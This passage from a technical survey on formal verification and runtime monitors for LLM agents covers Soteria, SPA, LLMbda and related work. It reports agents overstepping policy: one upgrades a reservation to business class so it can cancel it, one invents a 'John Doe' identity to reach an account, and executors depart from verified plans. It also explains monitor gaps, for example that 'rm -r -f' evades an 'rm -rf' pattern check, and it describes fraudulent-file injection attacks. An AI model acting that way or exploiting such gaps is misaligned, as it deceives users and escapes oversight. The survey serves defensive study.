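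The third condition is the hardest to meet. Some ordinary tasks require an agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, which is impossible if file contents can never become trusted. In a banking test, an LLMbda agent using Qwen3.7-plus completed 75% of tasks when it could use `endorse` and 62.5% when it could not. Endorsing data weakens only the protection against untrusted input, and Garby and colleagues prove that secrets remain protected.

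Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs under attack across three language models. In both, the attacker had replaced a file of payment instructions with a fraudulent one, and the agent's code had endorsed the contents. Removing `endorse` blocks this attack but also blocks the genuine payment, because the label records that the instructions came from a file, not whether they are genuine.

### A model treated as an adversary

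The same approach can limit what an agent does on a computer. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Each skill lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, treats the language model as an adversary that may request anything. Every request goes through one function, which accepts it only if its capability is on the list. If the agent can act on the computer only through this function, a request for an unlisted capability never takes effect. Scripts need a separate analysis because a script that the agent may run could open a network connection without making a request.

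Metere sets out to prove a stronger property than this argument supports. The formal definition requires every capability in the trace to be on the list, including those in requests that the system denied, so a hostile model can violate it by requesting an unlisted capability and being refused. The argument does establish the more useful claim that no unlisted capability takes effect. The accompanying software also falls short of the theorem about scripts, which requires an analysis that never misses an effect, because the software mostly searches the code for known patterns.

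Metere adds a search through sequences of requests to check that the system's log matches what happened. With ten listed capabilities, each request can use one of the ten or something unlisted, so there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, possible sequences of eight requests. Metere gives about 100 requests as a typical length, and no computer could list every sequence of that length. Sterling's induction avoids this problem by showing that no single step can lead from a good state to a bad one, which covers runs of any length. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) also uses induction to prove that an agent with an adversarial model never leaves the safe states. The proof assumes that the monitor sees every action and that each action's formal description matches what the action does.

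These assumptions can cover a lot of software. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents that treats the language model, tool results and plugins as untrusted. Its trusted components include Lean's kernel and compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel and the model provider's service. The paper states that it has no safety theorem for a whole session.

### When an unverified model is acceptable

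All of these proofs cover the program around the language model and leave the model itself unverified. They can still establish P, which is a requirement on the whole deployed system, including the model. If no sequence of answers can raise recorded spending above $100,000, the limit holds for the whole system, and verifying the model would add nothing to that result.

This kind of proof can be enough even when the model does difficult work, as with the plans that VAL checked. In Agentic Redux, too, the agents do the hard part, proposing changes, and simple code checks them.

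Engineers can test whether a proof is enough by imagining a hostile language model in the same program. If they would accept everything it could still do, they don't need to know anything about the real model. If not, P leaves out something that matters. The landing guard fails this test because a hostile model could choose the road with forty people on it over the field with two. Engineers could add the number of people to the aircraft's beliefs and require the site with the fewest. This would strengthen P, but the model would then only break ties, and a few lines of code could choose the site without it.

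Other requirements cannot become guards because the program cannot independently check whether an answer is right. The insurer's workflow needs the correct diagnosis from a patient's chart, and the payment agent needs to recognise a fraudulent instruction. A checker can still verify the steps around such a judgement. *Agentproof* (2026), for example, checks whether a workflow can reach a destructive tool or skip a human review, but does not prove that a model's output is true.

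Engineers can also explicitly assume that the language model judges well. *Lean4Agent* (2026) gives each step that uses a language model a precondition and a postcondition, then assumes that the model meets the postcondition whenever the precondition holds. Such a proof does not hold for every language model, so engineers have to measure how often the one they use is wrong, as with the insurer's charts. An error rate measured on ordinary charts would not apply to charts written to mislead the model.

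## Plans checked for each task and enforced by a monitor: Soteria

The landing guard and Sterling's meta-agent test one proposal at a time, so they can't determine whether an acceptable step leads to a useful result. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has a language model plan the whole task after deployment and uses no tools until a verifier has checked the plan. The agent resembles the aircraft that requests a landing plan after its engine fails and checks the plan before descending. But in Soteria a language model also carries out the plan, one tool call at a time, and may depart from the plan the verifier checked.

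### From an airline's policy to a checked plan

The main example is a customer-service agent for an airline. A customer asks it to cancel reservation RES123. The agent has tools for looking up a reservation, checking whether any of its flights have already flown, working out how long ago the customer booked, and cancelling. The cancellation tool accepts any reservation, even if the airline's policy forbids the cancellation.

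Before deployment, a language model turns the written policy into formulas about sequences of tool calls. People then review the formulas, go through the policy clause by clause and add missing rules. This took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks in the experiments. Errors in translation remain possible, as with PAT-Agent. The rule that the agent must confirm that no flights have flown before it cancels becomes

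∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true

For every cancellation c, an earlier check c′ on the same reservation must have returned "true" (≺ means "happens before"). Each tool also has a contract stating what must hold before a call and what will hold after it.

When the request arrives, a language model writes a plan in the form of a guarded transition system. This is a graph whose nodes are stages of the work and whose edges are transitions between stages. A transition can call a tool, and its guard is the condition under which the agent may take it. A first attempt at the cancellation plan, slightly simplified, looks like this:

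```
LOOKUP:       resv = get_reservation(id)        → CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hours = hours_since(resv.booked)  → CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hours ≤ 24                     → DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                         → NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel(id)                        → DONE
```

The plan respects another of the airline's rules, that customers may cancel within 24 hours of booking, but omits the check for flown flights. Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, whose verifier tries to prove that:

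- every tool call meets the condition in the tool's contract;
- every stage is reachable, and at every stage before the end at least one guard is true;
- every path through the plan obeys every policy formula.

To check the policy formulas, the translation adds a numbered log of tool calls. At each end point of the plan, Dafny must prove that the log satisfies the formulas for all values the tools' contracts allow them to return. On the path through DO_CANCEL, the log contains a cancellation but no flown check, so there is no c′ and Dafny rejects the plan. Soteria then sends the language model the formula that failed and requests another version, up to eight times.

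Adding a call to `no_flown` would not be enough. Dafny also considers the case in which the call returns "false", and the formula requires "true". The repaired plan has to branch on the result:

```
LOOKUP:       resv = get_reservation(id)        → CHECK_FLOWN
CHECK_FLOWN:  ok = no_flown(id)
              if ok                             → CHECK_AGE
              otherwise                         → NOT_PERMITTED
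```

Soteria also rejects plans with loops. A plan with no loops that can't get stuck must end, so every run that follows it to the last step reaches DONE or NOT_PERMITTED, as long as the tools respond. LMPlan's wrapper gave no such guarantee for its policies. But a refusal counts as an ending, so a plan that refused every customer could pass unless a contract ruled it out.

Large plans are harder to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellation and refunds. It verifies each sub-plan separately, and the main plan relies only on the sub-plan's contract. GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan 65 of 68 times with the library and 38 of 60 times without it. Planning took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per conversation turn, depending on the model. If no version of the plan passes in full, Soteria uses the best one and warns the executor about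 the formulas that Dafny could not prove.

### Carrying out the plan under a monitor

The executor is a language model that sees the remaining steps of the plan and chooses each tool call itself. Before a call takes effect, a monitor adds it to the log of actual calls, evaluates the formulas and blocks the call if it would violate one. For example, if the executor tries to cancel RES123 without the flown check, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message that the executor must call `no_flown` first. After each permitted call, the monitor checks the result against the tool's contract and aborts the run if they don't match.

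He et al. tested Soteria on 207 tasks. The 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks come from τ²-bench, in which a language model plays the customer. The other 43 come from Toolathlon and involve work with files, documents and a command line. The baselines were an agent with no guardrail and agents guarded by NeMo Guardrails, AgentSpec or Agent Behavioral Contracts. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each call, while the other two check calls against formal rules. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without violating any formula.

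| Language model | Airline: best baseline | Airline: Soteria | Retail: best baseline | Retail: Soteria | Toolathlon: best baseline | Toolathlon: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

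Soteria had the highest success rate in all twelve comparisons and no violations in any of them. No baseline avoided violations in more than 93% of tasks, even counting those it failed to complete. Soteria's success rate still ranged from 9.3% to 90.4%, so following every formula did not guarantee that the agent completed the task.

Some of the differences in the table are also less certain than they appear, because each task was attempted only once. When He and colleagues repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

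The large gain for Opus on the retail tasks is more convincing and probably comes from the plan. Without a guardrail, Opus often gathered everything it needed and then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the required change. It made the right kind of change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. With a plan that named the change and its details, it did so in all of them. A monitor alone could not have had this effect, because it only blocks calls.

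Writing a new plan at each turn of a conversation is expensive. With Opus, an airline task cost $0.80 under Soteria and $0.32 without a guardrail. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan each, and there Soteria was cheaper, at $0.43 compared with $0.97.

### Why a proof about the plan is not enough

He and colleagues also added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks. The table gives the share of tasks without a violation, followed by the success rate.

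| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74%, 44% | 54%, 32% |
| With verification | 80%, 46% | 56%, 32% |
| With verification and sub-plans | 80%, 50% | 58%, 38% |
| With verification, sub-plans and monitor | 100%, 60% | 100%, 62% |

Even with verified plans and sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini violated a formula in 10 of 50 tasks and Gemini in 21. If about 95% of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification, as in the separate test of sub-plans, then failed plans can explain only a few of its violations. In the rest, the executor must have departed from plans that Dafny had accepted.

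The argument for trusting a checked landing program depended partly on the aircraft running the same program A that AJPF checked. Soteria's guided mode does not meet this condition. Dafny proves that the plan satisfies the formulas, but the deployed agent is a language model that has read the plan. The model can make calls that are not in the plan, and the proof does not cover them. Verification made little difference to the number of violations because a correct plan does not ensure that the model follows it.

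The experiment does not show how much the proof contributes once the monitor is in place. Measuring this would require one run with the monitor and an unverified plan, and another with the monitor and no plan. AgentSpec is closest to the second, but its rules did not prevent every violation, so it is not the same monitor.

Soteria also has a strict mode, which runs only fully verified plans and lets the executor make only the calls that the plan allows at the current stage. If the executor proposes cancelling while the plan is at CHECK_FLOWN, the system refuses and lists the calls available there. The actual sequence of calls is therefore always the beginning of some path through the plan, so every safety property that Dafny proved for the plan also holds for those calls. Nothing later in a path can repair a safety violation at its beginning, so Dafny would have rejected a plan that contained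 one.

Strict mode also blocks harmless departures from the plan. Suppose the customer also asks the agent to look up reservation RES456, and the plan has no step for this. In guided mode the monitor allows the lookup because it violates no formula. In strict mode the executor can't perform it. He and colleagues recommend strict mode for high-stakes work where no deviation is acceptable, but the success rates they report come from guided mode.

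### Formulas looser than the policy

Soteria's 100% score needs the same caution as PAT-Agent's. He and colleagues count violations with the same formulas that the monitor uses to block calls. If a formula concerns only what must happen before a call, a working monitor makes a violation impossible whatever the executor proposes, by the argument for arbitrary answers. The score therefore confirms that the monitor works, but is little evidence of whether the agent followed the airline's policy. He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results, so the standard for counting violations was not fixed in advance.

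Several of the printed formulas permit more than the policy they represent. The full cancellation plan lets insured customers cancel only for health or weather reasons, but the formula accepts any insured customer. Another rule sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. Its formula accepts either amount in both cases, so an agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay.

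A third gap is that the printed formulas about cancellation allow a workaround that the paper itself gives as an example of bad behaviour. Without a guardrail, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. He and colleagues say the policy does not permit this workaround, and that the agent also skipped the flown check. The monitor would have required that check, but an agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again, passed the flown check and cancelled would have satisfied all of the printed formulas about cancellation.

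Other rules depend on information missing from the log, which records tool calls and their results but not what the customer said. For example, a retail formula requires the agent to give one of two permitted reasons for cancelling an order, and the agent can satisfy it by entering a permitted reason that the customer never gave.

The tool contracts are also assumptions, and they play the same role as the environment model E. The monitor can catch a tool that returns a result its contract forbids, but not a check that wrongly returns "true" for whether a flight has been flown because the airline's database is out of date. Similarly, AJPF couldn't detect people hidden under the trees.

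### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor that stops programs before they break a rule can't predict how a run will continue. Suppose the run so far violates a policy, but some continuation would satisfy it. The program might halt before that continuation happens, so the monitor has to reject the run at once, even though the run could have ended up satisfying the policy. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) uses this argument to show that any policy such a monitor enforces exactly must be a safety property.

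Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. Once the seller takes the payment, a monitor can block all its other actions until it provides the service. The monitor can't guarantee the service, because a seller that stops acting has taken no forbidden step.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. It can detect that an aircraft has missed a landing deadline, but it would have to stop time to prevent the violation. Schneider makes this point about a rule that limits how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program. According to *What Can Be Enforced?*, a 2026 paper on tool-using agents, later theory distinguishes actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe.

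Soteria's monitor blocks a call and lets the agent continue, but it can't make the agent take the right action. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a similar gate that can prevent wrong bookings, so the remaining failures are omissions, where the agent doesn't make the right booking.

A monitor can enforce more if it can also hold actions back and release them later. It could hold the customer's payment until the seller has provided the service. The seller might still never provide it, but then the payment would not go through. *Kairos* (2026) applies this idea to language-model agents. The system puts their file changes in a temporary copy and holds their outgoing requests until it decides whether to apply or discard them.

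Only two of Soteria's 98 printed formulas require a later step. After writing or editing a file, the agent must read it back to verify it:

∀c : Write. ∃c′ : Read. c ≺ c′ ∧ c′.path = c.path

This formula is always false immediately after a write, because the read has not happened yet. A monitor that blocked every call that made the formula false would never let the agent write anything. For such formulas, Dafny instead checks that every path with a write has a later read of the same file, and Soteria's monitor evaluates the formula on the whole log when the task finishes.

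Neither check can make the executor read the file. The executor may stop early or use up its limit of 100 steps, and by the time the final check reports the omission, the file has already changed. Even in strict mode, which can leave the executor only the call that reads the file, the executor can reply with text instead, and the system can only prompt it again.

For these two formulas, the 100% is an experimental result about four language models and doesn't follow from the monitor's design. Without a guardrail, Gemini wrote 281 files in the Toolathlon tasks and violated at least one formula in 21 of 43 tasks. With Soteria, it wrote 62 files and verified each one. A system like Kairos could guarantee that no unread file takes effect by keeping each write in the temporary copy until the agent has read it.

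Monitors also depend on recognising the actions they must block. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending one. Soteria's formula against destructive deletion searches commands for text such as `rm -rf`. The command `rm -r -f reports` does the same thing but contains none of the listed text, so it would pass. It would also pass a separate formula that protects spreadsheets and documents, because it names a folder and includes no file extension.

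### Does blocking prevent agents from finishing?

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found in *The Verifier Tax* that blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and complete. They tested two small open models on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In the monitored version, the same language model planned, acted and judged each proposed action against the policy. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the system accepted the last one anyway.

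The 94% is the interception rate for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. The results with and without this monitor were as follows.

| Model and tasks | Complete, no monitor | Complete, monitor | Safe and complete, no monitor | Safe and complete, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
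| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The rate of safe completion was below 5% without the monitor and stayed the same or rose slightly with it. The overall completion rate hardly changed. Blocking therefore did not make these agents safe, but the experiment does not show that it stopped them from finishing tasks they would otherwise have completed safely. The clearest drawback was that the versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for the finding as "Very Low", partly because nobody has replicated it.

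Most of the remaining violations involved invented information. In one run without the monitor, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The search succeeded and gave the agent access to an account. The monitor would probably have allowed this, because its printed instructions are to approve every identity search. Soteria's printed authentication formulas would accept the search too. They require an identity search before any change to an order, but the log can't show whether the name came from the customer.

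The agents also recovered poorly after a refusal. When the monitor rejected three proposals in a row, it gave the same reason each time, which suggests that the agent had not understood what to do instead. Sah and colleagues conclude that more retries would not help and that a monitor should suggest a safe way to continue. Soteria's plan serves this purpose because a blocked executor can look up the next permitted step in it.

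Blocking actions can even increase task completion. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that fixed checks before each action raised task success, because some of the blocked actions would have corrupted records and made the task impossible to finish. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which makes the language model replace a forbidden call with a permitted one. Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion rate from 66.1% to 70.6%.

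Soteria's results are mixed. If violations are ignored, adding the monitor on the airline tasks raised GPT-5.4-mini's completion rate from 54% to 60% and left Gemini's at 62%. But on Toolathlon, Opus completed 30.2% of tasks without a guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria, and Haiku fell from 16.3% to 9.3%. He and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness "need not be traded off", which holds for their airline and retail tasks but not for Toolathlon. Many of the unguarded completions broke a formula, so the main comparison doesn't count them as successes. Whether that is fair depends on the formula, since a file can be correct even if the agent never read it back.

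### Running the checked plan directly: SPA

A system can prevent its executor from departing from the plan by using an ordinary interpreter instead of a language model. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a language model writes one complete plan for each request before it sees any web page, email or tool result. Once the plan passes a checker, the interpreter runs its steps and can't add, remove or reorder any.

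SPA labels values for secrecy and trust, much as LLMbda does, but applies the labels to the plan before any tool runs. If a plan would pass an account number from an emailed invoice to a payment tool that requires trusted input, the checker rejects the whole plan. The labels also track decisions, so a payment that depends on whether an untrusted email contains a certain word is untrusted, even if the amount and account number come from the user.

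Plans can still include steps where a language model interprets text, for example to extract a date from an email. That model has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, and its answer keeps the labels of the text it read. The model can extract the wrong date, but it can't change the next step.

Unlike Soteria, SPA does not let the planner try again after a rejection. Girrens and Wang rule this out because a planner could keep revising an unsafe plan until the checker accepts it. The same danger arises when a language model revises a program against AJPF. SPA's interpreter also can't replan, so if a search returns an unexpected result and the plan has no branch for it, the run may fail where Soteria's executor could have improvised.

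They tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks with attacks hidden in the data that the agent reads. With the planner using the installed tools directly, the results were:

| | Without information-flow check | With check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Attacks that succeeded (of 949) | 4 | 0 |

Writing the plan before reading any outside data may have stopped most of the attacks, since only four succeeded without the check. The check stopped those four but also stopped about 53% of all trials, usually because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input. Many of these plans were for legitimate requests, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file. Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate requirements for each of a tool's arguments, or letting a plan raise a value's trust label after an explicit check. A payment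 tool could then accept an amount from an invoice while requiring the account number to come from the user.
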